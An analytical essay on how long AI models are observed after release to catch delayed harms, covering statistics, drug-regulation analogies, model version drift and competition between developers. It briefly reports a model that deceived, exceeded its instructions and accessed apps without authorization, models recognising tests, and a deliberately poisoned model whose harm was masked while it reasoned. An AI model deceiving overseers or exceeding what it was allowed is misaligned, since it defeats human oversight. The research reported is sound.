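When cases grow 2% a day and deaths follow after a mean delay of 50 days, the true death rate is twice the observed one. In the US outbreak of H1N1 flu, 2 of 399 confirmed patients had died by May 1, 2009, or 0.50%. Nishiura and colleagues corrected this to 1.23%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21% to 3.76%. They also tested the method on the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong. Using data up to March 27, they estimated that 18.1% of patients would die, and the final figure was 17.2%.

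Two deaths could not show how long flu takes to kill, so researchers estimated the delay from earlier H1N1 data. Developers have no comparable record, and they can't work out the longer delays from early reports alone. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) shows that such data fit equally well whether the delays seen so far represent all eventual cases or a thousandth of them. A curve can therefore fit the observed months perfectly and be wrong about everything after them.

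Ideally, a study would recruit people when they first start using a model and follow all of them, including those who are not harmed. This would remove the bias toward fast harms, but it still couldn't show what happens after follow-up ends.

### Rare harms and background rates

Suppose a soak finds no cases of some serious harm. If each of n people independently has a probability p of suffering it during the soak, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so with 95% confidence the risk is no higher than about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With 10,000 users and no cases, the risk is at most about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,300, at the same confidence level.

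That limit covers only harms that occur during the soak. Dividing it by the visible share gives the limit on the eventual risk. With the six-month median and everyone starting on day one, 10,000 users and no cases in two months are compatible with an eventual risk of up to 0.22%. If the soak lasts only 14 days, the limit is almost 6%. The review *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for events before reporting none. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update, for example, did not check for sycophancy.

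Most of the harms in question also happen to people who have never used AI. Researchers then have to detect an increase over a background rate, which takes far more people. To compare two groups with rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If 1.0% of people have a condition without AI and 1.1% have it with AI, a trial would need about 163,000 people per group to detect the difference. None of the chatbot trials discussed so far came close to that size, yet the same increase among 800 million users would mean 800,000 additional cases.

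A large developer does have that many users, so it can detect a rare harm that appears quickly. For a slow harm, a short soak period can require an impossibly large sample. Suppose the rise from 1.0% to 1.1% is the eventual effect and follows the six-month curve. After six months, half of the rise is visible and each group needs about 640,000 people. After two months, each needs 8.5 million. After 14 days, each needs about six billion, and the two groups together would exceed the world's population. If a harm has a minimum latency, no sample can reveal it before then. For example, if a firm recruits graduates once a year, a change in its graduate intake can't appear before the next recruitment round.

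A larger sample doesn't provide a comparison group either. People who talk to chatbots for hours may differ from those who don't, and a larger sample only lets researchers measure that difference more precisely. The obvious substitute is to compare users with the general population before AI, and vaccine researchers have tested how well this kind of comparison works.

*Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* (Li, Lai et al., 2021) examined 93 conditions that vaccines could not plausibly cause, comparing their rates after vaccination with rates in the general population a year earlier. In four large US databases, this method wrongly flagged between 20% and 100% of the conditions as safety signals, depending on the vaccine, database and adjustments. It rarely missed the artificial harms that the researchers had added to the data. Calibrating it against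 the 93 conditions removed most false alarms but made it miss more of the added harms.

Vaccine researchers at least have dated records of who received which product. For AI, a holdout group chosen before the release would be much more reliable than a historical comparison.

### The comparison with medicines

Drug regulators have decades of experience deciding how long to watch a product before approving it. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline agreed with US and Japanese regulators, covers drugs for long-term treatment of non-life-threatening conditions. It recommends treating 300 to 600 patients for six months and 100 for a year, with about 1,500 patients expected in total, including those treated more briefly.

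These numbers follow the rule of three. If 100 patients take a drug for a year and none has a serious side effect, regulators can be reasonably confident that the one-year risk is at most 3%. Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterize side effects that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. The guideline relies on evidence that most side effects first appear, and are most frequent, within a few months. It calls for larger or longer studies when animal tests or related drugs suggest that a side effect could appear later.

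Drug regulators accept short soak periods and keep finding problems afterwards. Downing and colleagues studied drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. Fortune (2017) reported that the median time from a drug's release to a safety event was slightly more than four years, and that most approval trials had followed fewer than 1,000 patients for six months or less.

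*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, February 2026) found that 130 of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, or 23%, later prompted an FDA safety action, such as a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a public safety notice. A 2007 law gave the agency stronger powers to monitor drugs on the market. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time from approval to action was 3.1 years for those approved before the law took effect and 1.8 years for those approved after. The difference in timing was not statistically significant when Doernberg and colleagues analyzed all the drugs and adjusted for their characteristics, so the shorter median may not reflect a shorter detection lag.

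Neither set of figures measures latency. A drug might cause liver damage within a week in 1 patient in 50,000, and regulators might still need four years to collect enough cases to act. For medicines, rarity explains part of the delay. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would quickly produce enough cases of a similarly rare harm, so the four-year figure doesn't show how long a soak period for AI should be.

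The analogy also fails because a soak that begins with public release exposes everyone who signs up to risk while evidence accumulates, whereas a few thousand volunteers take a drug under medical supervision before it is approved. If 100 million people start using a product on the first day and 1 in 1,000 will eventually be harmed, then under the six-month curve 13,600 will have been harmed after two months, and another 86,400 will be harmed later if people keep using it. A six-month trial with 600 people would reveal less about rare harms but expose far fewer people.

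A pill's effect on one patient also seldom depends on how many others take it, whereas a classroom changes once every student has a chatbot. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) treats social media as a complex system of interacting people, a description that also fits AI in schools and job markets. A trial of the usual kind would not reveal effects that arise from these interactions, however many individual patients it enrolled. Finally, the six-month standard for drugs rests on a long record of when side effects appear, and that record is not evidence of when AI's harms appear.

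### Detection lag and acting on less evidence

The calculations so far assume that someone notices each harm immediately. If detection takes a further time D, a soak of length T reveals only F(T − D) of the harms when everyone starts on day one. With a three-month lag, a six-month soak reveals 24% of the harms instead of 50%. With steady arrivals, it reveals about 5%. Cutting a month from the detection lag reveals as much as adding a month to the soak, and it need not delay any release.

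The psychologist Amy Orben and the computer scientist J. Nathan Matias think the lag has institutional causes. In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (2025), they argue that research on digital products moves too slowly to hold companies to account. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, they describe a cycle in which companies underfund safety research and leave it to independent scientists, who lack money and data. Good causal evidence then arrives late or not at all, governments struggle to regulate without it, and companies have even less reason to pay for research. Matias adds that a study can be out of date before it is finished, because products change every day or week.

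Orben and Matias propose public registries where people can report harms, and a system of "minimum viable evidence". Scientists now often have to prove that a product causes harm before anyone tests a remedy. Orben and Matias would require less evidence to start testing remedies, and would run those tests alongside research into causes. Panels of experts or affected people could set the threshold, which would drop further for a company that obstructed independent research. In the trainees' case, a firm could try days without AI as soon as a few managers reported weak debugging skills, instead of waiting for a three-year study.

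A lower threshold catches more real harms but also raises more false alarms. Suppose a monitoring group checks 200 possible harms, of which 10 are real. If its test catches 80% of the real harms and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the group raises 8 true alarms and about 10 false ones. If the group relaxes the test enough to catch 95% of the real harms using the same data, it will wrongly flag 20% of the harmless ones. It then raises 9 or 10 true alarms and 38 false ones.

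Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes the bind from a consumer organization's point of view: it faces accusations of overreacting if it acts early and watches the harm grow if it waits. It supports another of the pair's ideas, a public list of harms that would be serious if real. The list would help researchers decide what to study first, without implying that the harms on it were confirmed. Harms would move up, down or off the list as studies accumulated, which should make people less likely to rush to conclusions after a single study. The World Happiness Report (2026) warns of the risks of rushing, including unintended harm from policies based on overstated evidence.

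How serious a false alarm is depends on what it leads to. Orben and Matias want weak evidence to trigger tests of remedies, and running 28 extra small trials might be acceptable if it meant catching one or two more real harms. Withdrawing a model on the same evidence would be much harder to justify, since OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o distressed many people who had become attached to it.

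## Whether findings about one model hold for its successor

By the time researchers have enough evidence to act on, the model they studied usually has a successor. Iacono examined 40 studies published in the year to July 2026 in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026). The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study was published, and in 35 of the 40 at least one tested model already had a successor. Only three studies had clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model. Iacono picked the studies for variety, so they don't represent the whole field.

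Larger audits suggest that the lag is growing. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) found that in early 2023 the average medical study was published about four months after the release of the newest model it tested. By mid-2026, the lag was about 18 months. For randomized trials, the most rigorous design, the median was 21 months.

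Of the randomized trials, 62% tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies of such families, although there were only 22 such trials. Slow research was therefore not the main reason for the lag, and researchers could shorten it by choosing newer models at the outset. They could also report which version they tested, since half of the trials did not.

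In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the models in published evaluations with the best model available at the time of testing. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind on Epoch AI's index, or about nine months of progress at the recent rate. Most papers gave no test date, so this figure relies on estimated dates. Among the 746 papers that gave one, the gap was 3.5 points. Even so, about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

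Studying an old model is a problem only if the findings do not hold for its successor, and there are good reasons to doubt that they will. The successor has had different training and may respond differently to the same request. The product around it may have added memory of past conversations, or may offer to do a whole task where it used to give a hint. The users change too, as early enthusiasts give way to people whose employers told them to use the product.

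Much stays the same when a new model replaces an old one. Developers train successive models by similar methods, and if they reward answers that users like, each model will tend to be agreeable. The product is still available at any hour and does the work when asked. A trainee with a deadline has the same reason to ask it for finished code, and a lonely person has the same reason to talk to it.

Which argument is stronger depends on the harm:

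| Harm | What it depends on | What a new version could change |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery that encourages a rash decision | One version's manner | Any update could remove it or bring it back |
| Grief over a lost AI companion | Attachment to one version, and its withdrawal | Each retirement of a popular model could cause more |
| Trainees' lost practice | An assistant that does the task on request | Little, unless the product makes users try first |
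| Fewer entry-level jobs | What models can do, and at what cost | The harm could grow suddenly once a model can do a whole job |

Iacono proposes a similar division, in which claims about what models can do, or which is best, go out of date quickly, while findings about trust, learning and working habits often last longer. This is a reasonable starting point, but the last row of the table is an exception. If employers hire fewer graduates only when a model can replace them, a study that found no effect with a weaker model is weak evidence about the effect of a stronger one.

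### Changes in behavior between versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early demonstration that models change. It compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 answered the same questions. Accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. GPT-3.5 got much better at this task over the same period.

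Some differences between tests are only noise, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first comparing two samples from an unchanged model to see how much they differ. Chen and colleagues had made a similar check, and by Kaplan's account the same version gave different answers to 2.8% of repeated questions for one model and 7.0% for the other, far too little to explain a drop of 33 points.

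*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 conversations in which an AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behavior per turn as GPT-5, weighted by severity, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. A finding that GPT-4o flattered vulnerable users would therefore have held for GPT-5, but an estimate of how much harm GPT-4o did might not have.

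Kirgis and colleagues also tested GPT-5 through its API, the connection that programmers use. In August 2025, the API version showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behavior. In October, under the same name, it showed far more helpful than harmful behavior. The sample was small, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

Models that keep the same name sometimes change less than this. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) repeatedly asked chatbots to score political actions before the US midterm elections. After 25 days, the average score from Gemini, Sonnet and two settings of Opus had moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points, while on any one day those models differed from the others by 0.67 to 0.88 points. For these questions, a model's month-old answers were therefore a better guide to its current answers than a different model's new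 answers were.

Behavior also does not always move in one direction across versions. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in Gemini 3.0, a score statistically indistinguishable from Gemini 2.0's. The Gemini 2.0 result would therefore have predicted Gemini 3.0's sycophancy better than the more recent Gemini 2.5 result. A successor can also be worse than its predecessor, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

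Models of the same generation can differ even more. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Opus 5 was also less responsive to suggestions in general. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 changed its answer 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A firm that moved its trainees from one model to the other to save money could change their experience more than a new release would.

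The choice of test can also affect the comparison. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of a group of models on a test that mainly counts explicit agreement with users' factual claims, but as the least sycophantic on a test of subtler validation of the person. Researchers who switch tests between versions could therefore report a change in sycophancy when there was none.

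A test can also miss a change. Kaplan trained a small open-weight model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behavior looked normal even if three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it behaved worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan caused this change deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates have such effects. But businesses sometimes turn reasoning down to save time and money, and two versions that look alike in a developer's tests could then behave differently.

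### Effects on users of different versions

Similar behavior matters mainly because it suggests similar effects on people. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured those effects directly in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* for two models released about 19 months apart. They asked 1,510 Americans to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Before some decisions, participants talked for about three minutes with a chatbot randomly assigned to run on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

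In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the conversations drew people with opposite leanings closer together by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. GPT-5.2 seemed to do this slightly more than GPT-4o, but the difference was not consistently significant. The researchers also sent standard opening messages to 54 other models, all of which favored the user's leaning. Sycophancy showed no significant trend after 2024.

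This is good evidence that the finding carries over, because the same people faced the same kinds of decision with both models. But the trial measured a very fast effect, so it can't show whether months of such conversations would have similar results on both versions.

The replacement of GPT-4o is evidence about slower effects. When OpenAI first withdrew the model in August 2025, many users did not simply transfer their attachment to GPT-5. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 protest posts and found that 27% expressed a personal bond, such as companionship. Other users had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around them. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar reactions in Japanese and English, including one from a Japanese user who had cried all morning.

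Many of these users said that the newer models lacked warmth. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested that complaint with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. An automated grader scored the replies out of 10:

| Quality | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

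The change of model produced no statistically significant difference in empathy, but it did produce significant differences in the other two qualities, improving one and worsening the other. Some findings about a model can therefore hold for its successor while others do not.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behavior for a loss of empathy, but their data don't fully support this. They compared GPT-4o with the smallest model of the GPT-5 generation, and they tested them through the API, where Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved quite differently from the version on the website. Users may also have felt the loss of something an empathy score doesn't measure, such as familiar turns of phrase.

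A study of attachment to GPT-4o would have been a poor guide to how the same people felt about GPT-5, but a better guide to what happens when a developer withdraws a model people have grown attached to.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has developed a way to estimate, before release, how far a new model's behavior will differ from its predecessor's. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start with real ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details. They cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader counts how often the replies contain each kind of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about what the model has done. After release, the team repeats the count on real use to see whether the forecast was right.

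One advantage of replaying conversations is that the new model has little reason to suspect a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell evaluations from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

Across several GPT-5 releases, replay correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when a type of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Its worst error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, and they expect to be able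 to fix those differences.

They also compared replay with the simplest forecast, that each type of misbehavior would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. Many rates had hardly changed since GPT-5.2, so assuming no change worked well. It worked badly for the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which a developer can't identify without testing. Replay was closer in eight of those.

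Replaying old conversations with a new model cannot show how months of use would change people's habits, because the user's messages are fixed. Suppose a trainee asked Opus 4.8 to fix a faulty loop in June. Anthropic could give the same message to Opus 5 and see whether it was more likely to hand over finished code. But the trainee never saw Opus 5's reply, so nobody knows what she would have asked next. After six months with Opus 5, she might have stopped trying to fix loops herself, and her December requests would then differ from any in the June conversations.

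Replay could still make long studies more useful. If a cohort study spanning several model versions showed that trainees lose skills mainly when a model gives them finished code, a developer could use replay to check within days whether the next model gives finished code as often. The check would show whether the likely cause was still present, but it would not prove that the harm was the same size.

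### How quickly inherited evidence expires

Suppose a study finds that using a model slows trainees' learning by 0.20 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05. The 95% range for the true effect is 0.10 to 0.30. Now suppose that each new generation shifts the true effect up or down by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of τ. After k generations, the 95% range is:

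0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.05² + kτ²)

If τ is 0.05, the range is 0.06 to 0.34 after one generation. After three generations, its lower end is still just above zero. After four, the range is −0.02 to 0.42, so the study no longer rules out that the harm has disappeared. At the average interval between recent Opus models, four generations take about nine months.

If τ is 0.20, the range after a single generation is −0.20 to 0.60. Evidence can therefore become outdated gradually, over several small updates, or all at once, when a release changes the behavior that caused the harm.

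The best estimate remains 0.20 throughout. A developer could fairly say that an old study no longer proves harm from its current model, but not that time has made the model safe. By the same calculation, a study that found no harm becomes less reassuring with each release.

A larger original study would not help much. Even with no sampling error, it would rule out zero for four generations instead of three if τ is 0.05, and for none if τ is 0.20. A small follow-up is more useful. Suppose researchers repeat the study on the fourth successor with a quarter as many people and again find 0.20. On its own, the new study gives a range of roughly zero to 0.40. Combining it with the old study narrows the range to 0.05 to 0.35 if τ is 0.05, but barely changes it if τ is 0.20.

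Researchers can estimate τ only by measuring the same effect on more than one version, as Conlon and Schwardmann did with two. The shifts between versions may also not be random. Developers sometimes correct a fault after public criticism, which would make the harm smaller than the calculation suggests. They may also add a feature, such as memory, that makes every later version riskier.

### Rules for relying on an earlier model

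Regulators already have to decide when evidence about one product can be used to judge the next. Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Under the code, developers should have independent experts evaluate models that could pose large-scale risks. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a wiki article on the code, developers can skip this step if they show, partly through benchmark performance, that a model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a related exemption from publishing summaries of safety documents for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

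Such a rule makes sense for minor updates. Outside experts could hardly repeat every evaluation when a developer releases a new model or size about every five weeks, and their effort would be better spent on large changes. But benchmarks would be a poor test of similarity for many delayed harms. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's automated tests, even though it made the model more flattering. And if nobody has measured how the earlier model affected trainees' skills, the new model's effect is also unknown, even if the two are proven similar.

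US regulation of medical devices has had this problem for decades. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. That device may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older one. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2013) traced one artificial hip back through 95 earlier devices.

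The hip was DePuy's ASR XL, which the FDA cleared in July 2008. A blog post with the same title (2018) quotes the article's explanation that clearance means only that the FDA considers a device at least as safe and effective as an earlier one. Many of those earlier devices had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness. Even a device its maker had voluntarily recalled could serve as the comparison. Metal-on-metal hips reached patients this way without clinical trials, according to the University of California, San Francisco (2013).

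Citeline's *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips* reports that patients then needed repeat surgery much more often than expected. DePuy recalled the ASR system. In a chain like this, steps that each look small can add up to a large change. In the calculation above, 16 generations with a τ of 0.05 add as much uncertainty as one generation with a τ of 0.20.

The EU's exemption is safer than 510(k) in one respect, because the earlier model must already comply with the code. How much this helps depends on whether that model was fully evaluated or was itself exempted. To prevent a long chain of exemptions, a regulator could require developers to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders fully evaluated, instead of with its immediate predecessor. The developer would need a new evaluation once the accumulated differences became too large.

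Even that rule would not reveal a harm that nobody had looked for. The hips' high rate of repeat surgery came to light through national and international registries, which record the implants patients receive and what happens to them afterwards. AI has no equivalent record of which versions people used and how they fared.

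## Whether competing developers can wait

Developers could keep such a record without delaying any releases. A soak period is harder to adopt, because a developer has to hold back a finished successor while its rivals keep releasing theirs.

Suppose a developer serves a fifth of all AI users and keeps its current model unchanged for six months. If a quarter of those users leave for newer models elsewhere, the developer is observing 15% of AI users, and the other 85% are using its rivals' models. The users who leave are also unlikely to be typical. Heavy users gain most from a better model, and a delayed harm would probably appear in them first, so the soak period would lose its most informative participants.

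The developer would also bear all the losses from waiting, while its rivals would share the benefit. If the developer found that trainees stop learning when an assistant gives them finished code, every rival with a similar assistant could use that finding without having lost any customers. Each company therefore has a reason to let another company wait instead.

### The open-weight lag

If all the companies that keep their weights private agreed to wait, none would lose users to the others, but open-weight models would still catch up. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap on its index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

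If every closed developer stopped releasing models for six months while open-weight developers kept up their pace, open-weight models would match the latest closed models after four months and be two months of progress ahead by the end. Anyone could then download a model better than the closed ones, and nobody could withdraw it if it turned out to be harmful.

The four-month gap is an average, and individual gaps can be longer. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.60 on the index. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, from five months earlier, scored 153.45, although their uncertainty ranges overlap. A freeze might also slow open-weight developers if they learn from closed models. An open-weight model that matched Opus 4.8 on the index might still lack the manner or memory that makes people attached to a product.

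A soak of more than four months therefore can't reliably keep a level of ability from the public. It can still work as a study, because the trainees' firm could keep them on Opus 4.8 for six months whatever Moonshot released in the meantime.

### Qi's model of release timing

A government could impose the same wait on every developer. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, argues that this would make matters worse. Qi calls the paper preliminary and incomplete, but if the argument were right, it would be a serious objection to any required wait.

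Two firms start developing a model at the same moment, and each chooses when to release. A model's quality rises with development time, and the harm it does falls as quality rises. In Qi's worked case, quality after t months is 1 − e^(−γt), and a firm earns:

e^(−rt) × (1 − e^(−γt)) × market share

Here γ is how fast quality improves and r is the rate at which the firm discounts later income. The first firm to release gets a share α of more than half, and the second gets the rest.

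Take γ = 0.2 and r = 0.05 a month, with α = 0.6. A firm with no rival would release after 8.05 months, at a quality of 0.80, because further improvement would then no longer make up for the delay in income. A firm whose rival has already released has nothing left to race for, so it also waits until 8.05 months and earns 0.535 × 0.4 = 0.214. Going first becomes worthwhile as soon as it pays as much as following:

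0.6 × e^(−0.05t) × (1 − e^(−0.2t)) = 0.214

The solution is a release at t = 2.61 months, when quality is 0.41. At any later date, each firm would try to release just before the other, so competition makes the release earlier, until it reaches that point. If being first brought no advantage, the firms would wait the full eight months.

Qi then adds a mandatory delay between the day a firm announces that its model is finished and the day it may release the model. Work on the model stops at the announcement. Qi concludes that firms would announce earlier by the length of the delay. With a two-month delay, they would announce at 0.61 months and still release at 2.61 months, but quality would fall from 0.41 to 0.11.

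This conclusion does not follow from the payoffs in the paper. A two-month delay postpones both the leader's and the follower's income, so it multiplies both sides of the equation by e^(−0.1), which cancels. Firms would still announce at 2.61 months and would release at 4.61 months, with quality unchanged at 0.41. A firm that announced at 0.61 months would earn 0.060, whereas it could earn 0.194 by letting its rival go first and taking longer. Qi cancels the factor correctly in the appendix but then subtracts the delay from the announcement date.

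Qi also writes that a delay would raise quality if firms could keep improving their models during the wait, but that does not follow either. A firm would then lose nothing by announcing early, so both would announce two months sooner and release when they had originally planned.

| Rule | Announcement | Release | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | None needed | 2.61 months | 0.41 |
| Two-month delay, work stops (Qi) | 0.61 months | 2.61 months | 0.11 |
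| Two-month delay, work stops (recomputed) | 2.61 months | 4.61 months | 0.41 |
| Two-month delay, work continues (Qi) | 2.61 months | 4.61 months | 0.60 |
| Two-month delay, work continues (recomputed) | 0.61 months | 2.61 months | 0.41 |

The corrected delay doesn't change the model's quality. Whether it helps society depends on whether the model does more good than harm. With the weight that Qi gives harm in the paper's illustration, a model of quality 0.41 does more harm than good, and postponing it slightly raises welfare. The last row of the table is also a reason to start any waiting period from an event that a company can't bring forward without giving something up, such as the public release of its current model, rather than from a declaration that the next one is ready.

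Even without the error, the result would have little bearing on soaks, because the purpose of a soak is to learn something, and everyone in Qi's basic model already knows how much harm an AI model of a given quality will do. Work also does not have to stop during a soak, since the developer keeps working on the next AI model while the public uses the current one. Qi accepts that a delay could be worthwhile if work continued, if competition were weak, or if the review separated good AI models from bad ones.

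An extension of the model, in which a firm can first release to a fraction of the public, comes closer to a soak. The partial release limits the harm and gives the firm a signal about the true risk. The firm should start small, especially when the harm is more uncertain. But the larger the reward for being first, the shorter this limited stage becomes, which is a good reason to expect developers to cut soaks short if nobody requires them. The extension still can't represent a delayed harm, because the signal becomes more informative when the release is wider but not when it lasts longer.

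Qi also assumes that more development always makes a model safer. This is reasonable when a model gives dangerous advice because it is unfinished, but doubtful in the case of the trainee programmers, who may get less practice with an assistant that does more of the job.

### What developers did under pressure

Qi's more basic point, that competition brings releases forward, does not depend on the faulty result. Qi predicts that rivals will release at nearly the same time and cites November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models. Qi says this happened within six days, but the dates in the paper span up to 12 days. The cluster suggests that developers watch each other, but it doesn't fit the payoffs well, because a firm that released alongside its rival at 2.61 months would earn 0.178, less than it would earn by waiting.

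Outside experts also seem to be getting less time to test models before release, although the record is patchy. The blogger miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model and checked some of them. OpenAI began recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023. In 2025, METR had seven days with a version of GPT-4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its release. The institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo Research, a safety lab, gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

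The decline was not steady, since METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 but three weeks with GPT-5 in August 2025. The date recruiting began also doesn't show how long anyone had access to GPT-4, and developers' own tests may have lasted longer than any of these. Still, a company that gives outside testers a week before launch is unlikely to volunteer for a six-month soak period.

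According to Qi, Altman declared a "Code Red" inside OpenAI in December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources away from planned products to respond. Two months later, Anthropic, a company with an unusually strong public commitment to safety, revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. It dropped a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models when safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

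Qi treats the revision as directly confirming the model. Both companies later held models back within the same year, which makes that interpretation harder to accept.

OpenAI had already slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests, after finding that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems. It launched the model on September 3, 2026, first to a limited set of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that it was expected to be much better at working without human help.

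On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had also become more persistent in finishing tasks, and that the company had to weigh that ability against unauthorized behavior.

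The gap in OpenAI's releases was short. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates the next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, to November 17, 50 days after the company confirmed the cancellation. The released Astra models were therefore 75 days apart, compared with an average of 56 days between successive models in OpenAI's main line over the previous year. In the meantime, the company released two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, so many of its users had no break from new releases.

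The episode shows that a leading developer can cancel a planned flagship in a competitive market and return within two months. But OpenAI found the faults by testing the model before release, so the decision is weak evidence of whether it would hold back a model for six months after it had passed its tests, to look for harms that might not exist.

OpenAI also left little room to observe GPT-6.2 in limited use before a wider release, introducing it in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool and its API on the same day. Some early testers complained of unproductive loops and tasks the model abandoned too soon. OpenAI believes some of them had missed last-minute improvements, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*. If a model is still changing just before launch, early testers' findings may not hold for the version the public gets.

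Holding back a release also hurts a developer less than Qi's payoffs imply, because the developer can still use the model internally. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Some employees fear that executives will choose profit instead. A company that kept its best models internal would reduce the public's exposure, but researchers would not learn how those models affect ordinary users.

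### Agreements between developers

In Qi's model, firms ignore a promise to wait if breaking it has no consequences. If rivals can see a breach and punish it, both firms can gain by releasing later. Cooperation is easier when being first matters less and when firms care more about future income.

Rival developers could check a promised release interval much more easily than a pause in internal research, because product launches are public. They would still have to agree on what counts as a new model. OpenAI repeatedly updated GPT-4o under the same name, and a company could do the same with its current model while keeping a promise not to release a successor.

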